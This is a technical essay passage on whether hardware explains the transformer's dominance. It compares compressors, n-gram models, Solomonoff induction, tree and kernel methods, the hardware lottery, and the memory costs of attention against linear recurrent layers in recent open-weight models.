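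*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* proposes a way to pretrain RNNs in parallel, called Supervised Memory Training. A transformer reads the text so far and compresses it into a fixed-size memory, from which a second network has to predict what follows. The RNN then learns to produce each memory from the previous memory and the current token. Each of these updates is a separate training example, so the RNN can train on all of them at once, and no gradient has to travel back through the sequence. When the RNN later runs by itself, small errors build up, so a second, sequential phase teaches it to correct them.

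On five artificial tasks, the RNN trained this way beat the same RNN trained by ordinary backpropagation in every setting. With ordinary training, it struggled even with simple retrieval on long sequences. Since the architecture was the same, the failures came from the training method rather than from a limit on what the network could represent. This supports the view that the LSTM's long gradient path was a handicap separate from its slow computation.

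The evidence comes from small models, and the language test was to predict simple children's stories one character at a time. The method needs a transformer as a teacher, so it hardly shows that RNNs could have done without one. It also did not solve associative recall, the task of storing pairs of items and returning the partner of a given item.

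## Benchmarks of compressors and other non-neural learners

Every network in the comparisons so far learned by gradient descent, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. File compressors and models that count phrases also learn to predict text, but they use very little arithmetic. Some of them can in principle learn almost any pattern, and some can spread their training over thousands of machines. If universality and parallel training were enough, these learners should predict text about as well as transformers.

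### From predictions to bits and back

If a model gives a symbol the probability p, a compressor can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The total over a text is the loss, measured in bits, that developers minimize when they train a language model. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that pretraining therefore directly optimizes how compactly a model can encode its data.

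Arithmetic coding gets within a few bits of this size. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The compressor starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. "A" has a probability of 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The compressor divides this interval in the same way, and "I" gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36, whose width, 0.27, is the probability of "A" followed by "I". After the last letter, the compressor stores a binary number that identifies the final interval. A less probable text needs more digits because its interval is narrower. The decompressor uses the same model to make the same divisions and recovers the letters from the stored number.

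The conversion also works in reverse. For any compressor, the probability of a continuation is proportional to

2^(−extra bits)

where the extra bits are the amount by which the continuation lengthens the compressed file. If one continuation adds 2 bits and another adds 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the odds are 8 to 1. If there are no other candidates, the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.

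Compressors and language models can therefore be scored on the same test. The score is also relevant to practical ability, since *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that how well language models compress text correlates closely with their average benchmark scores.

### How three kinds of compressor learn

Lempel-Ziv compressors replace repeated strings with references to earlier text. In "the cat sat on the mat", the second "the " becomes an instruction to go back 15 characters and copy four. Learning consists only of remembering the text. gzip uses this method with a 32-kilobyte window, then gives more frequent symbols shorter codes.

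PPM (prediction by partial matching) counts which characters have followed each recent context. After "abracadabra", a version that uses two characters of context looks up "ra", which has occurred once before, followed by "c". Under a common rule, "c" gets a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/2 goes to an "escape" to the shorter context "a". This version ignores "c" there because the longer context has already covered it. Of the remaining characters, "b" has followed "a" twice and "d" once, so "b" gets 2/5, "d" gets 1/5 and a further escape gets 2/5. The total probability of "d" is therefore 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1, and it takes 3.3 bits to encode.

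Context-tree weighting avoids having to choose a context length. It works on bits, and for each context it estimates the chance of a 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) after a zeros and b ones. It then averages the prediction from the context's own counts with the prediction from the two longer contexts that extend it by one bit:

P = ½·P_own + ½·P₀·P₁

Each P is the probability that the method gives to all the bits seen so far in that context. Applied at every level, the formula averages over every way of choosing contexts. With contexts of up to five bits, there are 458,330 ways, but the program updates only six sets of counts per bit.

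Lempel-Ziv compressors are universal in the sense that, with unlimited memory, they approach the lowest possible number of bits per symbol for any source whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in a single long sample. They can approach it very slowly. For LZ78, a well-known version, the excess over this minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the length of the text, so halving the excess requires squaring the length, for example from a billion characters to a billion billion. PPM with a maximum context length is not universal in this sense, because the source may depend on older text.

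Context-tree weighting has a sharper guarantee for a narrower class of sources. Suppose each bit in a million-bit sequence depends on which of four contexts precedes it, and each context occurs 250,000 times. The method then uses fewer than 50 bits more than a compressor with the correct probabilities. Learning each context takes about ten of those extra bits. Language has a vast number of contexts that matter, and most are too rare for learning each one separately to save more bits than it uses.

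### Generating and classifying text with gzip

In June 2026, the programmer nathanrs released *gzipt*, a text generator whose only model is gzip. The user supplies a prompt and some text, such as 30,000 bytes of Shakespeare, and the program searches for the continuation that compresses best.

Choosing one letter at a time works badly because gzip produces whole bytes. Most letters leave the compressed file the same length, and the rest add a byte, which corresponds to a probability 256 times lower. gzipt therefore looks 24 bytes ahead and keeps the 32 best partial continuations at each step. *Can gzip be a language model?*, a post about the project, adds that gzip uses the fewest bits for references to nearby text, so the best-compressing continuation is often a copy of the text just generated. To limit this, gzipt gives gzip only the last 80 bytes of its own output.

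The sample output has speakers' names in capitals and some real phrases ("Pray now"), but it also has broken words such as "nocamest". Two consecutive speeches begin with the same words. The programmer admits that this sample is somewhat better than the usual output. Delétang and colleagues had already used gzip to fill in the missing halves of images, one row at a time, and found the results much noisier than those of Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind.

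A 2023 claim that gzip could outperform neural networks was about classification. Zhiying Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two texts by compressing them together. Two articles about football share names and phrases, so they take up less space compressed together than compressed separately. The researchers classified a new text by finding its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. *The gzip language model* (krz, 2023) is one of the blog posts that spread the news that this method had beaten BERT.

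The programmer Ken Schutte then found an error in the evaluation. The method used the two nearest neighbours, which often have different labels, and the code counted an answer as correct if either label was right. Suppose the nearest neighbour is right 80 percent of the time, and the second is right in half of the remaining cases. The code would report 90 percent accuracy, although always choosing the nearest neighbour's label would get only 80. With normal scoring, gzip lost most of its reported lead over BERT. Schutte also found that one dataset used the same texts for training and testing. Juri Opitz showed that comparing texts by the words they share works about as well as gzip or better, so compression contributed little to the remaining result.

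### Whether the model's size counts

Delétang and colleagues compressed enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, first without counting the model and then with its weights included at two bytes each.

| Compressor | Without model | With model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 23.0 |
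| gzip, 2,048-byte pieces | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Transformer, 3.2M parameters, 2,048-byte pieces | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2,048-byte pieces | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B, 2,048-byte pieces | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

LZMA2 is an improved Lempel-Ziv compressor with a much larger window than gzip's. The transformers predicted the text far better than LZMA2, even though they had to start afresh every 2,048 bytes. But the large models had learned from a huge amount of outside text, and Chinchilla may have seen some of the test file, because its training data included Wikipedia. The 3.2-million-parameter transformer had trained on the first tenth of the test file.

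Chinchilla's results on images and sound are harder to attribute to memorization. It compressed pieces of photographs to 48.0 percent of their size (the paper's abstract gives 43.4), compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG, although it was trained mainly on text. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the same images, while gzip reduced them to 68.6 percent. A transformer can thus be a much worse general predictor than gzip until it is trained on a lot of varied data. This fits one part of the hardware explanation, that the transformer's strength depends on training at a scale that fast hardware makes practical.

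Including the weights changes the ranking completely. Llama 2's seven billion weights take up 14 billion bytes, 14 times the size of the file. That size would be negligible next to a training set of trillions of tokens, so the last column is a poor guide to commercial language models. But it shows that a comparison on one gigabyte has to limit what developers can put into the program beforehand.

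Another way to count is to start from weights that take up little or no space and train while compressing. The compressor predicts the next stretch of text, encodes it and then updates its weights. The decompressor recovers that stretch and makes exactly the same update, so the final weights never have to be stored. The file size is then the sum of the loss over the whole training run. This measure favors methods that learn from few examples over those that reach a low loss only after many repetitions.

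### The compression leaderboards

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9 plus the size of the decompressor. The *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* require the decompressor to work without a network connection but allow developers to tune it to enwik9. Developers can therefore use outside training data without penalty, but anything the program keeps from it adds to the total size. The table gives selected entries, all from the March 2026 standings except tufazip. The times are from different computers.

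| Program | Method | Total, million bytes | Bits per byte | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tufazip | Transformer | 105.4 | 0.84 | About a week |
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107.3 | 0.86 | 2.8 days |
| cmix v21 | Context mixing, with an LSTM | 108.2 | 0.87 | 7.2 days |
| jax-compress | LSTM | 113.4 | 0.91 | 1.3 days |
| durilca'kingsize | PPM | 127.8 | 1.02 | 23 minutes |
| xz | Lempel-Ziv | 197.4 | 1.58 | 98 minutes |
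| CTW 0.1 | Context-tree weighting | 212.0 | 1.70 | 5.3 hours |
| gzip | Lempel-Ziv | 322.6 | 2.58 | 1.7 minutes |

nncp led in March. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, then used a transformer with 163 million parameters and took second place on 7 September. Tommy He trained a smaller model in advance, squeezed it into 4.33 million bytes and copied its two layers into twelve, which continued to learn during compression. The total includes those 4.33 million bytes. By 21 November, a dozen hybrid compressors could beat tufazip, but none of them relied on a neural network alone, according to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*.

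Hybrids of this kind usually build on context mixing, in which a program combines the probabilities from many predictors, most of them based on counts for different contexts. After each bit, the program gives more weight to the predictors that did well. cmix adds an LSTM to the mixture, so its score doesn't count as a non-neural result. The best entry in the table without a neural network is durilca'kingsize.

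tufazip's total is 18 percent smaller than durilca's, a much narrower gap than the one between either program and gzip. tufazip needed two Nvidia B200 GPUs for about a week, whereas durilca took 23 minutes. On one gigabyte of text, then, counting achieves most of what a transformer can learn, at a tiny fraction of the computation. The language models of Delétang and colleagues show what happens when the training data grow. Chinchilla's 8.3 percent is 0.66 bits per byte, well below any entry in the table, though without counting its weights.

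The LSTM program jax-compress produced a file only 6 percent larger than that of Bellard's nncp and ran for less than half as long. The two programs differ in size and computation, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a small gap at this scale fits the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, in which the LSTM fell further behind as computation grew. Using a neural network doesn't guarantee a good score, since another entry, lstm-compress, needed 174 million bytes, more than many programs that only count.

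The Hutter Prize uses the same file but allows only about 50 hours on an ordinary processor and less than 10 gigabytes of memory. In April 2026 the record was 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. *fx2-cmix* contains an LSTM. The prize forbids decompressors from receiving outside information, but the developers used an outside neural network to put similar articles next to each other, and the archive only has to contain the resulting order. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, adds a small network whose pretrained weights take up 23,002 bytes.

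tufazip's file is about 5 percent smaller than that record. A week on two of the fastest GPUs thus bought a modest improvement over an ordinary processor running a mixture of counting and a small LSTM. The limited amount of text probably explains this, because beyond some point a learner needs new data more than it needs faster arithmetic.

Programs with large pretrained models follow different rules. *ts_zip* uses RWKV, a recurrent network designed for parallel training, with 169 million parameters. Even without counting the model, it compresses enwik9 to 135.4 million bytes, which is more than durilca's total. Durilca can learn from the whole file and is tuned to this benchmark, and pretraining on outside text didn't make up for those advantages. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a pretrained transformer of 135 million parameters with n-gram counts and other light predictors. It reached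 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after the transformer's training data ended, so memorized text doesn't explain the score.

### Counting phrases in trillions of tokens

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts:

p(word | context) = count(context followed by word) ÷ count(context)

Training an n-gram model is almost completely parallel. Each machine counts the phrases in its share of the text, and a program adds up the counts in any order. There are no gradients, and no step has to wait for an earlier one. Ten years before the transformer, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google used 1,500 machines to build a 5-gram model from 1.8 trillion tokens in one day.

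N-gram models can also represent any pattern if their contexts are long enough, since a table can list a separate probability for every context. They can be trained in parallel too, so they should do well if universality and parallel training are sufficient.

On the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of news text, a well-smoothed 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6. In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues reached 30.0 with an LSTM, an advantage of about 1.2 bits per word. The LSTM did clearly better even though it had to process each text in order, which made it much harder to train in parallel than the n-gram model.

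Most long contexts never recur, because even trillions of tokens cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Suppose a model has to continue "the vet gently examined the limping ocelot's". If this phrase is not in the training text, a 5-gram model has to fall back on a shorter one, perhaps just "ocelot's". It can't use its counts for "the limping cat's", because "cat" and "ocelot" are unrelated entries in its table. A neural network represents both words as vectors, and similar vectors produce similar predictions, so what it learned about cats also affects what it predicts for ocelots.

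Smoothing only partly solves this problem. It moves some probability to unseen words and combines long contexts with short ones, but the short contexts leave out the words that made the long ones informative. More data helps only slowly for the same reason.

infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushed counting much further. It indexes up to five trillion tokens with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text sorted by the words that begin there. A program can then find every occurrence of a phrase of any length in a fraction of a second. To predict a token, infini-gram takes the longest ending of the current context that occurs anywhere in the index and counts what followed it.

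On held-out text, the model's most likely next token was correct 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. When the matching phrase had 16 tokens or more, accuracy was above 75 percent. But if the phrase occurs only once in the index, the model gives the token that followed it a probability of 1 and every other token 0. A single wrong prediction would then make its perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues measured perplexity only after combining the model with neural models. The combination lowered the perplexity even of Llama 2 70B, so exact long matches contain information that a large transformer doesn't fully use.

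Counting barely uses a GPU's matrix units, so a defender of the hardware explanation could object that it doesn't test that explanation. But counting needs so little arithmetic that using those units would hardly speed it up. It is at a disadvantage because more computation does not improve its predictions once the counts are complete, while neural networks keep improving when developers make them larger and train them for longer. The hardware explanation therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that fast parallel hardware helps a learner only if the learner can turn extra computation into better generalization across similar contexts.

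Non-neural learners also weaken the simplest form of the main rival explanation, that transformers dominate because they have direct access to old text. Lempel-Ziv compressors and infini-gram have this access too, and can copy a name or number exactly from far back, which makes them more like a transformer than an LSTM in this respect. Yet gzip predicts text much worse than the LSTM entries on the leaderboard, so direct access, like parallel training, is not enough without generalization.

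### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, has the opposite problem. It generalizes as well as any computable method could, apart from a fixed cost, but nobody can run it. It averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

The sum runs over every program q that makes predictions. The program's length in bits is ℓ(q), and q(x) is the probability it gives to the text x. A program 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 as much weight, and programs that predict badly lose influence as the text goes on.

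Each term in the sum is positive, so S(x) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives the guarantee that Delétang and colleagues set out:

bits used by S ≤ bits used by q + ℓ(q)

The predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of any program q by at most ℓ(q) bits. If the best program for a text is 8,000 bits long, the excess is at most 8,000 bits, whether the text has a million words or a trillion.

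The right-hand side of this inequality is essentially a leaderboard score, the size of the compressed data plus the size of the decompressor. tufazip's total therefore means that Solomonoff's predictor would need at most about 105.4 million bytes for enwik9, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, traces the contest to Marcus Hutter's work on a theoretical agent based on Solomonoff induction.

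No computer can calculate S exactly, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. Limiting the running time makes the search finite but not practical. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, or about 12 characters, and a machine that tested 10²⁰ programs a second would take 400 years to finish. The search is almost perfectly parallel, since each program can run independently, but that doesn't help enough when the total work doubles with every additional bit.

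CompressARC replaces this search with gradient descent. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, one of the inventors of Mamba, presented it in 2025 for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. For each puzzle, they trained a new network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone, without pretraining.

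The network takes in noisy numbers and outputs the puzzle's grids. The loss is the estimated number of bits of information in the inputs plus the estimated number of bits needed to correct the output. Minimizing it favors a short description of the puzzle, which tends to capture the rule instead of listing every square. The network also outputs the unknown answer grid, but the loss doesn't count corrections to it, so the network fills it in according to whatever rule it has found.

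CompressARC solved about 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles and 35 percent of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer GPU. Large pretrained models have since scored much higher. The method also depends on the network's design. Liao and Gu built in the assumptions that a rule should still apply if someone rotates the grids, swaps the colors or changes the order of the examples. Gradient descent can therefore find some short descriptions that an exhaustive search would never reach, but only if the network makes them easy to find. Solomonoff's guarantee does not apply to gradient descent, because it searches only a small part of the space of programs and can get stuck.

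### Decision trees and tabular transformers

Non-neural learners long had the lead mainly on tables of data, such as records of customers, patients or loans. Boosted trees, as in the program XGBoost, usually did best. XGBoost fits a small decision tree to the data, fits a second tree to the remaining errors, and continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Its prediction is the sum of the outputs of all the trees.

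Boosting is sequential because each tree depends on the one before it. A random forest grows its trees independently and averages them, so it is easier to train in parallel, but boosted trees usually predict better. Sequential training slows boosting only slightly because the number of rounds is modest and each round uses every row of the table, which provides plenty of parallel work. An LSTM has far more sequential steps, with much less work in each.

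*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) investigated why trees did better on 45 datasets, mostly cut down to about 10,000 rows, by changing the data and measuring the effect on each learner. Smoothing the targets made trees worse but hardly affected neural networks, which suggests that the original data contain sharp jumps that trees represent easily. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap, since such columns hurt ordinary feedforward networks more than trees. After a random rotation mixed the columns together, neural networks did better than trees, because a tree splits on one column at a time and benefits when a column, such as age or income, has a meaning of its own.

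None of these reasons involves hardware. All of the methods train quickly on tables this small, so the learner with the more suitable inductive bias won.

Transformers have since overtaken trees on many of these tasks through pretraining. Noah Hollmann and colleagues published the second version of TabPFN in *Nature* in January 2025. They trained a transformer on about 100 million artificial datasets to infer relationships from examples. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the labels of the rest in one pass, without changing its weights. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours.

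Which learner does best on tabular data depends on the size of the table and the time available for tuning. TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 datasets, found that pretrained transformers excelled on smaller tables. It also found that boosted trees were still strong competitors, though other neural networks had caught up with them when given enough time and when several models were combined. In November 2025, TabPFN-2.5 extended the pretrained approach to tables of about 50,000 rows. In early 2026, the TabICLv2 paper reported that its pretrained transformer, without tuning, beat a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5.

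This reversal fits a combination of the two explanations. Fast hardware allowed training on 100 million datasets, and the transformer's weights could store what those datasets had in common. Boosted trees have no comparable way to benefit from other tables, so more computing power would not have let them do the same.

### Kernel methods on GPUs

Kernel methods suit GPUs much better than trees do. Training compares every pair of examples, stores the similarities in a matrix and solves a system of linear equations. Most of that work consists of matrix operations with high arithmetic intensity, so a kernel method can keep a GPU as busy as a transformer does.

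The difficulty is that the work grows much faster than the number of examples. For n examples, the matrix has n² entries, and an exact solution takes about n³/3 multiplications and as many additions. With a million examples, the matrix takes up 4 trillion bytes in 32-bit numbers, the memory of 50 H100s. With a billion examples, the multiplications alone come to about 3 × 10²⁶, roughly nine times the operations Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. That model learned from 15 trillion tokens, each of them a training example. Approximate solvers need far less computation, but they must leave out some of the detail in the matrix.

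An ordinary kernel also measures similarity by a rule that its designer fixes in advance. Even a universal kernel needs separate examples for "cat" and "ocelot", as an n-gram model does, if its rule treats them as no more alike than "cat" and "invoice". A neural network learns which inputs to treat as similar. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed in 2024 that kernel methods can learn this too. Their recursive feature machines alternate between solving the equations and adjusting the kernel to emphasize the features that affect the prediction most, and they did very well on tabular benchmarks. Older kernel methods lacked this ability even when they made full use of the GPU, and adding it improved their predictions on the same hardware.

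## What past and present systems show about hardware and architecture choice

Kernel methods can keep a GPU busy and still lose to other methods, so suiting the hardware does not guarantee success. Some good ideas in computing have also lost out for decades because no available machine ran them well.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the best-known example of an idea that lost this lottery at first. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to train large ones. Neural networks took over only after researchers began training them on GPUs, which were developed for video games. The blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, contrasts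 two projects from 2012. Google's DistBelief trained a network on tens of thousands of processor cores, while AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, needed two GPUs.

Software can have the same effect. LISP and Prolog, the main languages of AI research in the 1980s, were suited to manipulating symbols and logical rules. This made rule-based systems easier to work on than neural networks, regardless of which had more promise.

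Hooker suggests that capsule networks, a design for recognizing images, may be a recent idea that lost out because of hardware. Their neurons are arranged in small groups, called capsules, that each represent a part of an object and its orientation. Several rounds of voting among the capsules then determine which larger object the parts belong to. The aim was to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles, which convolutional networks do badly. But the voting consists of many small operations instead of a few large matrix multiplications, so capsule networks run tolerably on ordinary processors and very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Their failure to spread is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the idea.

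### Telling luck from merit

Nobody can rerun history with different chips, but comparing architectures at equal computation is a partial substitute. Transformers outperform LSTMs in those comparisons, which suggests that they did not win by luck alone, although researchers had also spent far longer tuning transformers.

Another test is whether a losing design succeeds once someone finds an efficient way to run it. The clearest case is DeltaNet, which the MIT team made parallel in 2024. By the summer of 2026, two of the leading open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, used descendants of DeltaNet in about three quarters of the layers that pass information between tokens. A poor fit with the hardware had limited the use of a good idea. But both companies kept attention in the remaining layers, so DeltaNet's success did not show that attention had won only by luck.

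Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, argues against Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery and attributes most of the differences between brains and deep networks to their hardware. The operations that are efficient on a GPU differ from those that are efficient in a brain, yet both systems work. If Beren is right, a design is good partly because it suits its hardware.

How much luck was involved then depends on how arbitrary the hardware is, and its suitability for matrix multiplication is not very arbitrary. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than multiplying it, so almost any fast digital chip will be more efficient on programs that use each number many times, as large matrix multiplications do. A network built from these multiplications therefore owes less to luck than one that suits only one company's instruction set.

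### Whether the chips or the transformer came first

Vaswani and colleagues trained the first transformers on P100s, which had no dedicated matrix units. NVIDIA introduced those units with its next data-center GPU, the V100. It announced the V100 a month before the transformer paper appeared, so it can't have designed the units for transformers.

Google's first TPU is even better evidence, because LSTMs were one of its main uses. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported that in July 2016 LSTMs accounted for 29 percent of the chip's work, simple feedforward networks for 61 percent and convolutional networks for 5 percent. But the two LSTMs they tested ran at only 3 to 4 percent of the chip's peak speed. This TPU only ran networks that were already trained, and it had to return results quickly, which kept batches small. Still, Google had a strong commercial interest in making LSTMs run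 fast on it.

Transformers later influenced GPU design as well. NVIDIA gave the H100 a "Transformer Engine" that manages 8-bit arithmetic in transformer layers. The B200's exponential unit had fallen behind its matrix units, and NVIDIA doubled the exponential unit's speed in the next version, Blackwell Ultra, specifically to make attention faster.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) proposes changes to both chips and models so that they fit each other better. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has many alternative feedforward networks, called experts, spread over many chips, and each token goes to only a few of them. DeepSeek calculates that a chip can exchange this data with other chips without delaying its computation if it does no more than 6,144 operations in the time its network link can carry one byte. The report asks chip makers to aim for such a balance instead of adding ever more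 bandwidth. It also proposes replacing the model's activation function with one that needs no exponentials or divisions, so that the chip's matrix units sit idle less.

Chips built for transformers therefore can't explain why transformers won between 2017 and about 2020, but they may help explain why they stayed ahead. Hooker warns that specialized hardware makes unusual ideas harder to try. A new chip takes years to develop, so its designers must plan for networks that already exist. SIGARCH adds that researchers may not notice this difficulty while nearly all AI runs on matrix multiplication.

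### Other companies' chips

Transformers also dominate on chips other than GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and its 2025 report describes the Gemini 2.5 models as transformers. DeepSeek tested its method for spreading experts over many chips on both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors, and reports that the method ran ordinary workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives.

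The popular explanation is too narrow in naming only GPUs. NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips all have large matrix units that can process data much faster than memory can supply it, and this combination favors parallel training. The success of transformers on TPUs and Ascend chips makes it unlikely that they depend on some quirk of NVIDIA's products. But this is weaker evidence than three independent tests would provide, because Google and Huawei designed their chips for the same kind of work. An independent test would need a fast chip built on other principles, such as one that runs long chains of small steps with almost no delay.

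Whether Ascend chips favor full attention over linear attention also depends on the setting. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) argues that linear attention is essential on small Ascend processors for devices outside data centers because memory is so limited.

### The memory cost of generating text

Developers call a transformer's store of earlier keys and values the KV cache. Its size is easy to work out for the 109-billion-parameter model that Lai, Xu and colleagues describe in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). The version with full attention has 41 layers. Each layer has 64 query heads but only four key-value heads, so 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. Keys and values have 128 numbers each, and a 16-bit number takes two bytes:

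2 × 41 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 83,968 bytes per token

The first 2 is for a key and a value. At 100,000 tokens the cache takes up 8.4 GB, so nine users with contexts of that length would nearly fill an 80 GB H100, even without the model's weights. At a million tokens a single user would need 84 GB. If query heads didn't share keys and values, the caches would be 16 times larger.

The cache also slows generation, because the chip has to read all of it for every new token. At 100,000 tokens, this takes an H100 about 2.5 milliseconds. The chip does only about 16 operations per byte it reads, one for each query head that shares the data, and it would have to do about 295 for computation to take as long as reading. Serving many users together does not raise this ratio, because they share the model's weights but each has a separate cache.

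A linear RNN avoids this growth. According to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in K3's linear layers keeps a single 128 by 128 matrix. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that generating a token moves about eight bytes per matrix entry, because the program reads and rewrites the matrix in 32-bit numbers. That is 131 KB per head, or 8.4 MB for a layer with 64 heads. An attention layer in the MiniMax model reads 2,048 bytes for each earlier token. The two layers therefore move the same amount of data at 4,096 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens the attention layer moves 24 times as much.

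This estimate roughly agrees with what developers report. MiniMax (2025) puts the theoretical crossover at a few thousand tokens, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites work in which linear attention becomes faster at about 8,000 tokens. The first transformers translated single sentences, and GPT-3 had a context of 2,048 tokens, so the compute that recurrence saves on long inputs hardly mattered then. It became important when people began using models as agents that read whole code repositories.

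### Why the recurrent state is not always cheaper

Companies save a great deal by reusing work between requests, which is called prefix caching. When a user sends a tenth message in a conversation, the first nine have not changed, so the program can load their stored keys and values instead of computing them again. When K3 launched, a million input tokens cost $0.30 if cached and $3.00 if not, and more than 90 percent of input tokens in coding work were cached (Kimi, 2026). At exactly 90 percent, the average price is $0.57, less than a fifth of the full price.

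Attention makes such reuse simple. If two requests share their first 50,000 tokens, the program keeps the keys and values for those tokens and drops the rest. A recurrent state at token 60,000 already mixes in the last 10,000 tokens, and the program can't remove them, so it needs a copy of the state saved at or before the point where the requests diverge. Saving a copy at every token would use more memory than attention does. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, saves K3's states every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. So the memory that K3's linear layers use in practice still grows with the text, but much more slowly than attention's.

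Attention now takes less memory and computation as well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token for everything that grows with the context, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model needed. At 100,000 tokens that is 89 MB, compared with 8.4 GB for the MiniMax model with full attention. DeepSeek achieved this by merging the entries of neighboring tokens, sharing them between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers. Each token also attends to only some of the stored entries, so lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million adds only about a quarter to the computation per generated token. Saving memory is therefore a strong argument for recurrence over the 2017 transformer, but a much weaker one for recurrence over recent transformers.

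### What open-weight models use

Developers now reduce the resources attention uses in two main ways. Some build hybrid models that combine attention with linear RNN layers, and others use sparse attention, which keeps the softmax but limits each query to a small part of the text. The table shows how recent models from five open-weight families pass information between tokens.

| Model | Developer | Layers that connect tokens |
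|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 69 linear layers (Kimi Delta Attention), 24 full-attention layers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 23 Mamba-2 layers, 6 attention layers |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 38 layers with sparse attention, 2 that see only nearby tokens |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Sparse attention over up to 2,048 selected tokens |

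*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the ratio for Qwen3.5, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the layer counts for K3. All five use some softmax attention, but none uses ordinary full attention throughout. Pure recurrent models have trouble recalling details, which is the obvious reason to keep some attention layers despite the compute and memory they require.

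The split between the two approaches does not follow company size or nationality. Zhipu's GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in February 2026, while GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's linear layers. In the United States, Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* counts four developers, including IBM and NVIDIA, that released hybrids in the last three months of 2025. DeepSeek has also varied its design. In the earlier V4-Flash, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers selected 512 entries each, and 20 read a cache in which one entry stood for 128 tokens.

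### How good the developers' comparisons are

MiniMax ran the best-controlled comparison in this group. Lai and colleagues trained the 109-billion-parameter model twice on 3 trillion tokens, once with full attention and once with sparse attention. In the sparse version, a small extra component scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens, and each group of query heads attends to the 16 highest-scoring blocks. The two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. On MMLU, full attention scored 67.0 and sparse attention 67.2. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long inputs, full attention scored 75.0 at 32,000 tokens and sparse attention 77.5.

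At a million tokens, sparse attention cut the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4. On NVIDIA's H800, it made prompt processing 14.2 times as fast and text generation 7.6 times as fast. The speedups were smaller than the reduction in computation because selecting and gathering the blocks also takes time.

The design also shows how much the matrix units still shape attention. Selecting individual tokens would be more precise than selecting blocks, but it is hard to turn into large matrix multiplications. Even with blocks, a program that handles one query position at a time does only about 16 operations per byte. Lai and colleagues raised this to about 85 by reversing the order of the work, so that the program loads each block once and processes all the queries that selected it.

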